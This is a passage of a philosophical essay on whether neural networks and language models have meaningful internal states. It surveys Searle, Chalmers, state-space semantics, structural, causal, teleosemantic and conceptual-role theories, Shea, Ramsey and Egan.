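In 1980 Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. The person receives pages of Chinese writing and follows the rules to produce Chinese replies that make sense to the people outside. The rulebook is a program for conversing in Chinese, and the person runs it by hand. Searle concluded that a computer running the program would understand no more Chinese than the person does. The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle found this ridiculous. The disagreement is hard to settle because our intuitions are poor evidence about a room that might take months or years to complete a single exchange.

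Chalmers works instead with a shorter argument that Searle gave in 1984 and came to prefer:

1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
2. Minds have semantic contents.
3. Formal, or syntactic, structure entirely defines a computer program.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for having a mind.

"Syntax" here means rules that handle items by their shape or numerical value alone, and "semantics" means content. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

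Few people deny that minds have contents, though Searle means narrow content. The premise about programs is true of a program as a set of instructions. A computer that runs it also has a location and perhaps a camera, which is why the conclusion includes the words "by itself". Adding a camera would not give the computer narrow content, since narrow content cannot depend on the surroundings. That leaves the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

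Searle's argument covers neural networks too. It is about symbols in the sense of any items that a computation operates on, and these include activations and weights. An objection that networks don't manipulate symbols would have to use "symbol" in its other sense, an item that stands for something.

### Patterns above the rules

According to Chalmers, the premise about syntax is false as it stands. Whether a nerve cell fires depends on its inputs, and the physical laws that govern it can be stated without reference to what anyone is thinking about. If "syntactic" means following rules that don't depend on meaning, then brains are syntactic, yet they have content.

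Searle could reply that a brain is more than its formal description. He holds that the brain's physical operation causes content, and obeying the laws of physics is not the same as running a program. The example therefore shows that steps which ignore meaning can add up to something that has it, but it does not refute his narrower claim that running a program is not enough to produce meaning.

Chalmers then looks for a narrower premise that keeps what seemed right about Searle's. He suggests that syntax at one level is never enough for content at the same level. The rules of grammar apply to words, and words are also the things we interpret, so following the grammar cannot supply their meaning. The same is true of a program that moves the symbol ELEPHANT around. In a distributed network, however, the rules apply to single units, while the representation of elephants is a pattern across many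 units.

The narrower premise allows such patterns to have content but gives no reason to expect it. A sand dune also has a shape above the level of its grains, and that shape has no meaning. Chalmers therefore needs a positive account, which he calls internal grounding. On this account, a representation should have enough internal structure to carry content of its own. He distinguishes this from causal grounding, which would connect a representation of dogs to actual dogs.

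A bare symbol such as the token ELEPHANT has no internal structure that makes it better suited to represent elephants than apples. A distributed pattern can reflect what it represents, because the patterns for similar animals overlap. This overlap is also useful when the network processes an unfamiliar animal. The network produces a pattern close to those for similar animals, so it treats the new animal much as it treats them.

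Chalmers's evidence that the structure matters is the exchange test from the last section. A program still runs after two symbols swap codes, but a network stops working properly if its patterns for elephant and dog swap places. He concludes that the specific pattern is responsible for what it represents.

### Exchanging everything at once

The test changes two patterns and leaves the others alone. The result is different if we move all the patterns together. Suppose two units represent animals, and a later unit should come on only for animals with trunks. It has a weight of 5 on each connection and a bias of −30, so it comes on when the weighted sum is above 30.

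Now suppose we replace the first unit's value with 0.6 times the old first value plus 0.8 times the old second value. We also replace the second unit's value with 0.8 times the old first value minus 0.6 times the old second value. Geometrically, this reflects the whole space. To compensate, we mix the weights into the two units in the same proportions and change the later unit's weights to 7 and 1.

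| | Old pattern | Sum with weights 5 and 5 | New pattern | Sum with weights 7 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (5, 0) | 25 | (3, 4) | 25 |
| elephant | (3, 4) | 35 | (5, 0) | 35 |
| rhinoceros | (0, 5) | 25 | (4, −3) | 25 |

The dog and the elephant have now swapped patterns. The trunk unit still comes on only for the elephant, and any other later unit would also work as before if we adjusted its weights in the same way. For any two patterns of equal length, some reflection exchanges them.

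Like the rotations in the last section, this works only for units that pass on their totals unchanged. For such units, nothing about the numbers 3 and 4 themselves can make the pattern (3, 4) mean *elephant*, since in an equivalent network the same pattern belongs to the dog. The distances between patterns are the same in both networks, with the elephant about 3.2 from the rhinoceros and 4.5 from the dog. If internal structure gives these patterns their meaning, it must do so through their relations to one another and to the weights applied to them.

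### The same defence for symbols

This makes distributed patterns much more like ordinary symbols. If we swap two codes everywhere in a program, including in every instruction that uses them, we also change the tokens and preserve the relations. If relations are enough for content in the network, we need a reason why they wouldn't be enough in the program.

Chalmers partly concedes this. He says the most promising reply on behalf of symbols is that they get their content from how they interact, so that the content is external to each token but internal to the system. He adds that it might then make more sense to attribute the content to the pattern of interactions than to single tokens. That would be a real change for symbolic AI, whose founders Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took each basic symbol to stand for something.

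Programs and networks still differ in where they store the relations. A program can use a separate rule to record that elephants resemble rhinoceroses, while a network can hold the resemblance in the patterns themselves, which is why networks generalise so readily. This is a good reason to build networks, but it doesn't show that only networks have content.

Searle would reject the relational defence in both cases, because he thinks that relations among meaningless items can't make any of them meaningful. His position has some appeal, because someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese could learn how thousands of words relate to one another and still not know which one means *elephant*. The relational view has to explain how a web of relations can supply meaning when the dictionary doesn't supply it to this reader.

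### Meaning as position in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland developed the best-known relational theory for neural networks, called state-space semantics. In this theory, a concept is a region of activation space, and two concepts are similar in content when their regions are close together. Churchland illustrated it with a space for faces in which each dimension stands for a property such as the width of the nose. His picture had three dimensions, but he thought a realistic space would need at least twenty.

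Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, continued a dispute with Churchland that began in 1992. They ask what gives the dimensions of his semantic space their content. If the representation of a face gets its content from its position on the nose-width dimension, that dimension can't get its content from the representations of faces without circularity. Churchland could answer that the dimensions get their content from causal contact with the world. They reply that if contact with red things is enough for a representation of red, contact with dogs should be enough for a representation of dogs, and the space isn't needed to explain the content of either.

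They also ask how two minds could share a concept. If one person locates Nebraska partly by its distance from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara, their spaces have different dimensions. The same problem arises for networks with different numbers of hidden units, since three units give a three-dimensional space and ten give a ten-dimensional one.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing the distances between patterns. They gave two networks the same inputs and recorded the hidden pattern that each input produced in each network. Within each network, they measured the distance between every pair of patterns, then calculated how well the two lists of distances correlated. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space does not change the result, and the networks can have different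 numbers of units.

Their networks learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The researchers encoded the samples in four ways, to imitate species with different senses. Three encodings were based on how much light a sample reflected at various wavelengths. The fourth gave each sample a serial number from 001 to 627 and fed its three digits to the network. The samples were already in order of colour, so these numbers were not entirely arbitrary.

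Networks with three hidden units had correlations above 0.87 when they were trained on the same encoding and above 0.8 when they were trained on different wavelength encodings. The serial-number networks matched the others somewhat less well. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 when they shared an encoding. The hidden distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (0.23 for wavelengths and 0.33 for serial numbers), so the networks weren't simply copying their inputs.

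This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same arrangement. The evidence about different senses is weaker, because the wavelength encodings already resembled one another before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. In the second experiment, the correlation between wavelength networks and serial-number networks was only about 0.3, which the authors attribute to shorter training.

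Churchland called the method a decisive answer, but Fodor and Lepore objected that it compares brain states and that similar brain states need not have similar contents. They were right to ask for a further argument. The method also assumes part of what a theory of content should explain, because it pairs the two networks' patterns by the colour sample that produced them. A researcher must therefore already know which point in each network goes with which sample.

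Neuroscientists use the same idea, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to mistaken conclusions about mechanism. For instance, if every photograph of a cow shows grass and every photograph of a car shows tarmac, a system that responds to animals and vehicles could have the same distances between its states as one that responds only to the ground. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* criticizes the field for accumulating many competing measures of similarity, so whether two systems have "the same structure" may also depend on the measure.

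Even a perfect measure of similarity might not be enough for belief. Fodor and Lepore point out that being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A landscape with a tiger may look much like one without, but it matters which one you believe is there. Jacobson, in *Anxiety about the internal*, likewise argues that similarity can't give a state conditions under which it is simply true or false. A commenter replied that similarity can still give a state conditions of accuracy, just as a model aeroplane can resemble its original more or less closely. That seems enough for a kind of content, but on the standard view the content of a belief is a proposition, which is true or false.

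### Finding the labels from the relations

A harder test is to identify each pattern from the relations alone, without the pairing. Suppose a network has one pattern each for dog, elephant, tractor and car. We know how similar these things are to one another, but not which pattern goes with which thing. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the names.

If the similarities form a square, we can give it a quarter turn or flip it over without changing any distance, so eight of the 24 assignments fit equally well. But suppose the four lie on a line, with dog at 0, elephant at 1, tractor at 4 and car at 6. The six distances between them are all different, so each distance identifies one pair. The patterns 1 apart must be dog and elephant, and the patterns 3 apart must be elephant and tractor. The pattern in both pairs must be elephant, which determines the other three, so only one assignment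 fits.

The weekday circle is more like the square. If its seven points were evenly spaced, 14 of the 5,040 possible assignments of days to points would fit, and nothing in the circle could make a particular point mean Monday. The points' connections to the rest of the model would have to determine which day each one means.

Most words have less regular relations, and researchers have used this irregularity to build bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. They learn a vector for every word from text in one language, then do the same separately for another language. One method, published in 2018 by Mikel Artetxe, Gorka Labaka and Eneko Agirre, first lists each word's similarities to all the other words in its own language, sorted from highest to lowest. Words with similar lists in the two languages are paired to make a rough dictionary. The program then finds the rotation that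 brings these pairs closest together, takes each word's nearest neighbour in the other language as its new translation, and repeats these last two steps with the improved dictionary.

This partly answers the worry about the Chinese dictionary. Its owner could in principle work out what the words mean by matching the relations between them to those between words in a language the owner knows. The method assumes that people use the two languages to talk about roughly the same things, and that both sets of vectors reflect this in the same way. Even two sets of English vectors can be hard to match if different algorithms produced them, a problem Mareike Hartmann and colleagues examined in 2018. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the vectors that different models assign to texts, again without paired examples.

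In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) takes such results to show that language models learn more than how words relate to one another. If they had learned only that, he argues, nobody could have extracted bilingual dictionaries from them without translated examples. He says the models have weak reference, which means alignment with another representation of the world rather than with the world itself.

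His premise is doubtful, though. These methods match relations among words, and the result is a link from one word to another. Dictionary induction shows that the relations are rich and irregular enough to identify words. That is a substantial finding, but the method could succeed even if neither set of vectors referred to anything. Søgaard also cites alignments between language models and image models, which are better evidence because at least one of the two models was trained on something other than text.

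Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, went further and read content from a network's connections without running it. The networks classified handwritten digits and had ten output units, one per digit, each with 50 weights from the layer below. Lässig measured how similar each unit's weights were to every other unit's, shuffled the units and tried to recover their digits from these similarities. As a reference, he used a table of average similarities from five networks whose labels he knew. For each of ten test networks, he tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the units and chose the one that best fitted the table.

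This method identified every digit correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden units. In networks trained without it, accuracy was 38 per cent, against 10 per cent for guessing. When Lässig used only two units at a time, the method did no better than chance, which was inevitable because the distance between two points is the same in either order. The table also worked for networks with different hidden layers. A separate program estimated how far each input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, and its estimates explained up to 84 per cent of the variation in distance.

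Lässig compares these states to conscious ones, which he thinks must fix their own content without an outside decoder. His method still needs the five labelled networks. Without them, we could find out that a unit plays the same part in many networks, but not that it stands for sevens. He replies that his decoder discovers structure rather than imposing it. He adds that a program could identify from the weights whether a network had trained on digits or on pictures of clothing (99.8 per cent of the time with dropout). But that program had been trained on labelled examples of both and only had to choose between the two.

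The difference between 38 and 100 per cent is also awkward for the relational view. If these similarities determined the content, the output units of the networks without dropout would have much less definite content, even though both kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

### Newman's objection

In all these cases, someone has already chosen what to match the network with, such as another language or a set of labelled networks. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed how much depends on that choice when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that perception gives us knowledge only of the structure of the outside world.

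We can pair the four patterns at 0, 1, 4 and 6 with any four spoons, in any order, and call two spoons "3 apart" whenever their patterns are 3 apart, and so on for the other distances. Logicians count any list of pairs as a relation, so the spoons now stand in relations with exactly the same structure as the patterns. We could do the same with any four things. The claim that something outside the network shares its structure therefore means only that there are enough things outside it.

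So structure alone doesn't determine that the patterns are about dog, elephant, tractor and car, or that the relation is similarity. We have to decide both before the distances can narrow the 24 possible assignments to one.

We could refuse to count relations made up for the occasion. That would exclude the spoons, but not four villages on a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 4 and 6, because distance along a road is a natural relation and the villages match perfectly. Such coincidences are much less likely with larger structures, since a thousand concepts have 499,500 distances between them. But a large structure can still have a rival that matches for a reason. If the ways people use colour words mirror the similarities among colours, a network that matches one will also match the other.

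Søgaard's first answer to Newman is that the matches are not trivial, because the measure of distance in a language model is fixed. This does not help, since Newman's trick is to invent a relation among the spoons, which leaves the network unchanged. Søgaard's second answer is that a "world model" is by definition a graph of interpretable relations. This does block the trick, but he explains "interpretable" as matching dimensions that we recognise, such as distance in time or space. If our recognition helps to decide what a state is about, some of the state's content comes from us. The theory can avoid this only if some fact about the network selects one relation over the others.

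### Whether the system uses the resemblance

Most defenders of structural theories look for that fact in how the system uses the resemblance. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sets out what this would take. He starts from a story by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. The octopus can reply to a message about coconuts but has never had any way to connect the word to the fruit. Language models trained only on text seem to be in the same position.

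A structural theorist can answer that relations inside a model may match relations among things, even if the model was trained only on words. Researchers have found such parallels. In some models, the distances between the patterns for colour words modestly match the distances between the colours. In others, directions in activation space correspond to the dates of events or the locations of landmarks. Williams argues that these findings are not enough, because structural correspondences are everywhere. He also requires that later processing be sensitive to the internal relations, and that the system's success depend on how well those relations correspond to the thing represented.

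Many structural theorists accept conditions of this general kind. Their standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a certain spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to be active together, so the connections among them form something like a map. In several models of navigation, the rat uses this map to find a short route before it sets off, and it finds better routes when the map is more accurate.

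The condition on processing excludes relations that have no effects. For example, nerve cells might differ slightly in colour, and the differences might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between patterns can also have no effect. In the trunk network above, we could double the first unit's values and change the trunk unit's weights from 5 and 5 to 2.5 and 5. Every total would stay the same, but the elephant would now be about 5.7 from the dog and 6.1 from the rhinoceros, so its nearest neighbour would be the dog instead of the rhinoceros. The change in distances makes no difference to the trunk unit because it responds only to the weighted sum. Models that rescale their lists of numbers at each layer allow less of this stretching, so researchers have to check each relation in each model.

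Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When a language model named the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector that moved the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing China led to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only made the right city more likely. Still, the model seems to use a relation between patterns, namely the distance and direction from a country's pattern to its capital's.

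Being sensitive to a relation doesn't settle what the relation represents. Distances among patterns in a frog's brain might match, by chance, distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and the frog's brain might respond to the distances among its own patterns. The asteroids would still have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies. The condition on success excludes them, and it would exclude the four villages too, unless the network had a task that involved the road. This is the best answer to Newman so far, because it selects the relation by what the system does rather than by what we recognise.

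This answer makes content wide, so it isn't fixed entirely from the inside. As Williams notes, success depends on a system's surroundings and tasks, so two identical networks with different tasks could differ in content. That content might still be original, but structural correspondence with this condition can't supply the narrow content that Chalmers wanted from internal grounding.

Some structural theorists also require that the system itself be able to evaluate its information, for example by comparing several sources and detecting when they disagree (Mamak and Miłkowski 2025, *Meaning from matching*). A typewriter responds reliably to keystrokes but cannot evaluate the text they produce. By this standard, a network that relied on an internal map but could not detect errors in it would not yet represent anything.

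A language model may succeed because its internal patterns mirror geography, or because they mirror how people use place names, and it is hard to tell which. Williams asks us to imagine that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answers "Warsaw" would then be wrong about Poland but still right about what people are likely to write. He thinks that a model trained only to predict text has the task of producing likely words, while training on human ratings of its answers can give it the task of getting facts right. But even a model trained only to predict text might use a map of the world to do so, so knowing a model's task doesn't settle what its patterns represent.

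An experiment by Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to testing this. They found directions in two language models that tracked latitude and longitude, then pushed the pattern for a city away from its correct position while the model was predicting the city's country. Accuracy fell sharply. Pushing the pattern towards the correct position helped only a little. However, both models were trained only to predict text, so Williams thinks the experimenters should have measured how likely the answers were, not whether they were true. The experimenters also didn't test the rival structure.

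He proposes an experiment to test whether a model's patterns represent countries and cities or words. Texts mention Australia more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could shift the patterns towards the true capitals in one trial and towards the more common word pairs in another, and compare how much each shift improves the model at its own task. If the shift towards the capitals helps more, that is evidence that the patterns represent countries and cities, and if the shift towards the word pairs helps more, that is evidence that they represent words.

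## Whether meaning comes from causes, functions or an interpreter

Structure inside a network can narrow down what its patterns represent, but Newman's objection suggests that something outside the network must determine exactly what they represent. Many theories of content start with factors outside the network instead.

Suppose a language model has a hidden state, perhaps a direction in activation space, that becomes active for text about dogs and sometimes for text about wolves. If the state represents dogs, its activation for wolves is an error, but if it represents both dogs and wolves, its activation is correct in both cases. It might also represent only the word "dog" and not the animal. A theory of content should let us determine which of these is true, and why.

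### Causes and information

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Informational theories replace "reliably causes" with a measurable correlation. The standard measure is mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which Yetman (2025) also uses in *Representation in large language models*. Here H(X) is our average uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y.

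Suppose a network reads 1,000 passages of text, 100 about dogs, 50 about wolves and 850 about neither. The state is active for 90 of the dog passages and 10 of the wolf passages. Those 10 are all about wolves wearing radio collars. The word "dog" occurs in all 90 dog passages that activate the state and in no others. The other 10 dog passages use words such as "spaniel".

| Candidate content | Passages it fits | Active for how many of them | Active by mistake | Mutual information (bits) |
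| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.34 |
| dog or wolf | 150 | 100 | 0 | 0.33 |
| the word "dog" | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0.39 |
| dog, or wolf with a collar | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0.42 |

The content that correlates best is one that nobody would have proposed. This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen, because whenever a state responds to some things by mistake, adding those things to its content improves the correlation. If content is whatever correlates best, the state can hardly ever be active by mistake.

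The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the troublesome contents contain an "or". He also pointed to a second difficulty, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains. A dog affects a person's brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and the brain state correlates with every link in that chain. In a language model, the chain runs from the dog to someone who wrote about it, then to the words, and then to the numbers that stand for them.

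Fodor's solution was to rank the causes. Perhaps wolf text activates the state only because dog text does. If dog text stopped activating it, wolf text would stop too, but dog text would still activate it if wolf text stopped. Because the wolf connection depends on the dog connection in this one-way fashion, the state means *dog*, and its activation by wolf text is a mistake. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, objects that Fodor leaves out what makes the dependence hold. In a trained network, it holds because of how someone trained the network, so it is the training that gives the state its meaning.

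Fodor's ranking also seems to give the wrong answer for a language model. Dogs can activate the model's state only through words. If the words stopped activating the state, dogs would no longer activate it either, but the words would still activate it if all dogs died. By this test, the state represents a class of words rather than dogs.

If a state's content came from its causes, it would be original, meaning that it wouldn't depend on an interpreter. It would also be wide, meaning that it would depend partly on the world outside the model. An exact copy of the model in a world where "dog" was the word for cats would have the same internal state with different causes, and therefore different content.

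### Functions and training

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, explains error by comparing it to malfunction. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of indicating dogs even when a wolf sets it off. Fred Dretske gave a related account in which a state can acquire such a function when an animal learns to rely on it.

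Neural networks are shaped by training, which, like evolution, is a process of selection. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, proposes looking at what training optimised an activation vector for, as well as what the vector responds to now.

For the dog state, this distinguishes two possible cases that look the same in the table. In the first, the state's activity on wolf text improved the model's predictions during training, because words such as "paw" and "fur" often come next in both dog and wolf text. Training would then have strengthened the response to wolves as well, and the state would have the function of indicating both animals. In the second, the state's activity made the model predict "leash" and "owner", which was usually wrong for wolves, but wolf passages were too rare for training to remove the fault. The state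 then means *dog*, and its response to wolves is an error.

Selection history helps less in deciding whether a state means dogs or the word "dog", since both were present in training whenever the state proved useful. Philosophers have long argued over a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark thing moving past. Evolution favoured frogs that caught flies, but the flies were also food and small dark moving things. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the single correct content here.

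The dog state's content is wide, because it depends on history. It is harder to say whether that content is original. The coin tester in a drink machine has its function only because the machine's owners want quarters, and people also choose what a language model trains on and what counts as a good prediction. But nobody chose to give the model a dog state or decided what it should indicate. Its content is derived if it is enough that someone set the training goal, but original if derived content requires someone to interpret the state itself.

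In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This "swampman" behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory nothing in its head means anything. The equivalent for a language model would be a faulty disk that happened to write the exact weights of a trained model. The accidental model would give the same answers about dogs, but on Millikan's theory its dog state would have no content.

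Many people find that hard to accept. Landau and Keren report that by 2018 Shea had partly conceded the point, holding that swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. This applies less well to an accidental language model whose weights no longer change, although people might keep the model because its answers were good, which would be a kind of selection. In 2003 Shea had argued that the verdict should depend on why we attribute content. If we do it to explain how a system came to succeed at something, it is reasonable that a system with no past successes should have no content.

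A commenter on the dialogue rejects the appeal to history altogether. Mistaking a cow at night for a horse is an error, the commenter says, because it leads to bad predictions about what a flashlight will show. If the viewer expected either animal with equal confidence, nothing would have gone wrong. By this standard, the dog state is wrong about a wolf whenever it makes the model expect a leash and the text continues with a caribou hunt. The accidental model could make the same mistake. But a language model predicts the next words, so a bad prediction directly shows only that the model was wrong about the text.

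### The part a state plays in reasoning

The commenter's proposal is close to conceptual role semantics, the view that a state's content depends on what leads to it and what it leads to in the system's reasoning. Text about barking and leashes activates the dog state, which makes the model more likely to continue with "pet" or "vet". On this view, the state means *dog* if its role resembles that of the concept *dog* in a person's thinking.

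Conceptual role semantics has to specify which connections count as part of a state's role. If the connection from text about wolves to the dog state counts, the role belongs to a concept that covers both animals, and there is no error. If it doesn't count, we need a reason to exclude it, which is the disjunction problem again. However, a role made up entirely of connections inside the system would be the same in any exact duplicate, so of the theories in this section, conceptual role semantics has the strongest claim to provide content that is intrinsic in the strict sense as well as original.

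Logical words are the most favourable case, because "and" doesn't refer to anything in the world. On a common view, someone means *and* by a word if they are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A language model could follow these rules. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that following them amounts to meaning *and* only if A and B already express propositions. They point out that an electronic AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, has the same structure, though its inputs may only be voltages. (Unit B in the staircase network is such a gate.)

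A defender would answer that no state's content has to be fixed before the others', because the whole web of roles fixes the contents of all the states together. A web this large has fewer accidental matches than a single AND gate does, but Newman's objection still applies to it.

### Shea's clusters

All these theories assume that we know which item has the content, but in a network we also have to work that out. Shea points out that researchers often look for the meaning of each hidden unit and treat a pattern of activity as a combination of those meanings. This tends to produce contents that are long lists of alternatives joined by "or", and that differ between networks that do the same task equally well.

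Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters of activation patterns. Training often gathers a hidden layer's patterns into such clusters. Patterns that are close together send nearly the same signals to the next layer, so the network responds similarly to the inputs that produced them. He compares this to a digital computer in which every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. We can explain what the computer does without knowing the exact voltages. As he notes, the comparison is imperfect because later layers may respond to differences within a cluster.

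Suppose we train a small network to label descriptions of animals "pet" or "wild". To find the content of a cluster, we would:

1. run the training examples through the finished network and keep those it labels correctly;
2. group the hidden patterns of these examples by how close together they are;
3. look for a property that the examples in one group share, that sets them apart from the other groups, and that is relevant to the label.

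If a network's activity forms one cluster for passages about dogs, another for cats and a third for wolves and foxes, activity in the dog cluster represents that the animal described is a dog. If a new passage about a collared wolf produces activity in the dog cluster, the network misrepresents the wolf as a dog and will probably label it "pet".

This deals with the disjunction problem. Even if some wolves in the training set landed among the dogs, the network wrongly labelled them "pet", so the first step removed them and they can't turn the content into *dog or wolf*. If we had trained the network to tell the dog family from the cat family, the same wolves would have been labelled correctly, and the cluster would mean something like *canine*. Shea also rules out arbitrary combinations, such as *red or blue or green or yellow*, by allowing only properties that could figure in laws of nature.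 The task excludes *dog or wolf*, but this rule wouldn't, because dogs and wolves are so closely related that many zoologists put them in one species.

Shea infers that clusters have content from networks' success with new examples. A new description may differ numerically from everything in the training set, yet land in the right cluster and get the right label. He argues that we can explain this only by mentioning a property of the animals that the cluster tracks. The same kind of explanation covers failure. In an unpublished but much-repeated case, a network learned to pick out photographs that contained tanks, then failed completely on a new batch. The tank photographs in the first batch had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the difference in light.

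Shea writes that his "content proposal does not endow networks with original intentionality". The hidden clusters get their content from the outputs, and the outputs get theirs from the modeller who decided what counts as correct. For brains, he suggests that purposes due to natural selection could take the modeller's place. A language model in its first stage of training falls somewhere between these two cases, since the right answer is the word that came next in the text and nobody has to label it.

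It is less clear how to apply clusters to such a model, because Shea's main examples sort each input into one category, while a sentence about a dog in Paris in the rain activates several features at once. The patterns for those features add up, so the combined pattern may not be close to the patterns for other sentences about dogs. A direction for *dog* may be a better vehicle, but we could still use Shea's third step to ask what it represents.

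### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey was a graduate student at San Diego in the 1980s, when researchers there were developing new connectionist models. He kept asking how a network's internal units functioned as representations, and the answer was often a shrug and "what else could they be doing?" In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argued that most of these units are not representations.

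A theory of content specifies what a state represents, assuming that it represents something. Ramsey asks how the state serves as a representation within the system, which he calls the job description challenge. He accepts that some states meet it. For example, when a computer program solves a problem by building a model of something, the symbols in the model stand in for parts of that thing. But hidden units, as people usually describe them, only respond to certain inputs and affect what happens next, which Ramsey says makes them relays. We could explain everything the dog state does by listing what activates it and which words it makes more likely, without calling it a representation of dogs.

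Shea's argument from new examples is one possible reply, since a list of causes and effects for each input doesn't explain why the network keeps getting new inputs right. That is a good reason to mention dogs in the explanation, but not yet a reason to say that the state represents them. We explain why a lock opens for a newly cut key by the key's shape, but the lock doesn't represent keys. Shea's full account offers more than the argument from new examples, because it also distinguishes correct states from mistaken ones.

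Another reply is that some hidden layers do contain models. Shea describes a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships. Its internal structure reflected people's ages and nationalities, although nobody had given it that information. If relations among the network's patterns mirror relations among the people, and the network uses those relations to reach its answers, it seems to meet Ramsey's own standard.

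Facchin argues that this standard doesn't separate structural representations from the detectors that Ramsey calls relays, because even the most demanding account of how structural representations work also applies to some of those detectors. Facchin concludes that structural representations fail the challenge too. Someone who is sure that maps in the brain are representations could instead conclude that those detectors are also representations. Either way, the challenge gives no special reason to exclude neural networks.

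### Content as a gloss

Egan agrees with Ramsey that we can explain a computation without saying what in the world it is about, but she thinks talk of content is still useful. In one of her examples, from David Marr's theory of vision, a device early in the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how sharply it changes from place to place. This device is defined by the mathematical function it computes. It would compute the same function in a brain in a vat, or as part of an ear. Its states therefore have mathematical content, in that its inputs represent the numbers that go into the function and its outputs represent the results.

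A theorist explains how the device helps someone see by adding that its states represent light and, at later stages, the edges of objects. Egan calls this added description an intentional gloss. It connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain, and we choose it partly for convenience.

She illustrates this with Visua, an imaginary mechanism whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. In an exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently, the same states correlate with shadows. A publisher asks for one textbook to sell on both planets, so its author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The description is true on both planets, but readers hate it because they wanted to know how they see edges, and the publisher goes back to separate editions.

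On this view, the dog state has the mathematical content given by the function its layer computes, perhaps a certain weighted sum. If we are explaining how the model answers dog owners' questions, we might say that the state represents dogs, which makes its response to wolves an error. If we are explaining how the model tells canines from cats, we might say that it represents canines, which makes the same response correct. Each gloss has to fit how the model uses the state and the ability we are explaining, but no further fact settles which content is the real one. Content about dogs or canines is neither original nor narrow on this view. The mathematical content is narrow, since it doesn't vary with the surroundings, but it is about numbers rather than dogs.

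Egan's view fits the way researchers work with networks. They often label a feature "dog" and relabel it when they find that it also responds to wolves, without supposing that the model has changed. But the view does not fully explain why a gloss about dogs is appropriate for this state but not for a rock. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that even if content is a matter of interpretation, something has to make a system eligible for it. Egan partly answers this by requiring that the system use the state in the right way, which depends on facts about the system that hold whether or not anyone interprets it.

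### The dispute over language models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from two premises that the outputs of language models are meaningless. The first is that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, takes it for a flying bat and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said still seems to be false, because she meant the animal. The second premise is that language models have no such intentions, not even the unconscious kind that ordinary speakers have. If an ant happened to trace the same sentence in sand, we could read it, but the ant would have said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we read meaning into a chatbot's answers in the same way.

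Their case for the second premise relies partly on a mistaken description of the models. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word refers to an animal or sports equipment. That is true only of the vector the model starts with. In later layers, the vector for "bat" after "the cave was home to a" differs from the vector after "the batsman picked up his".

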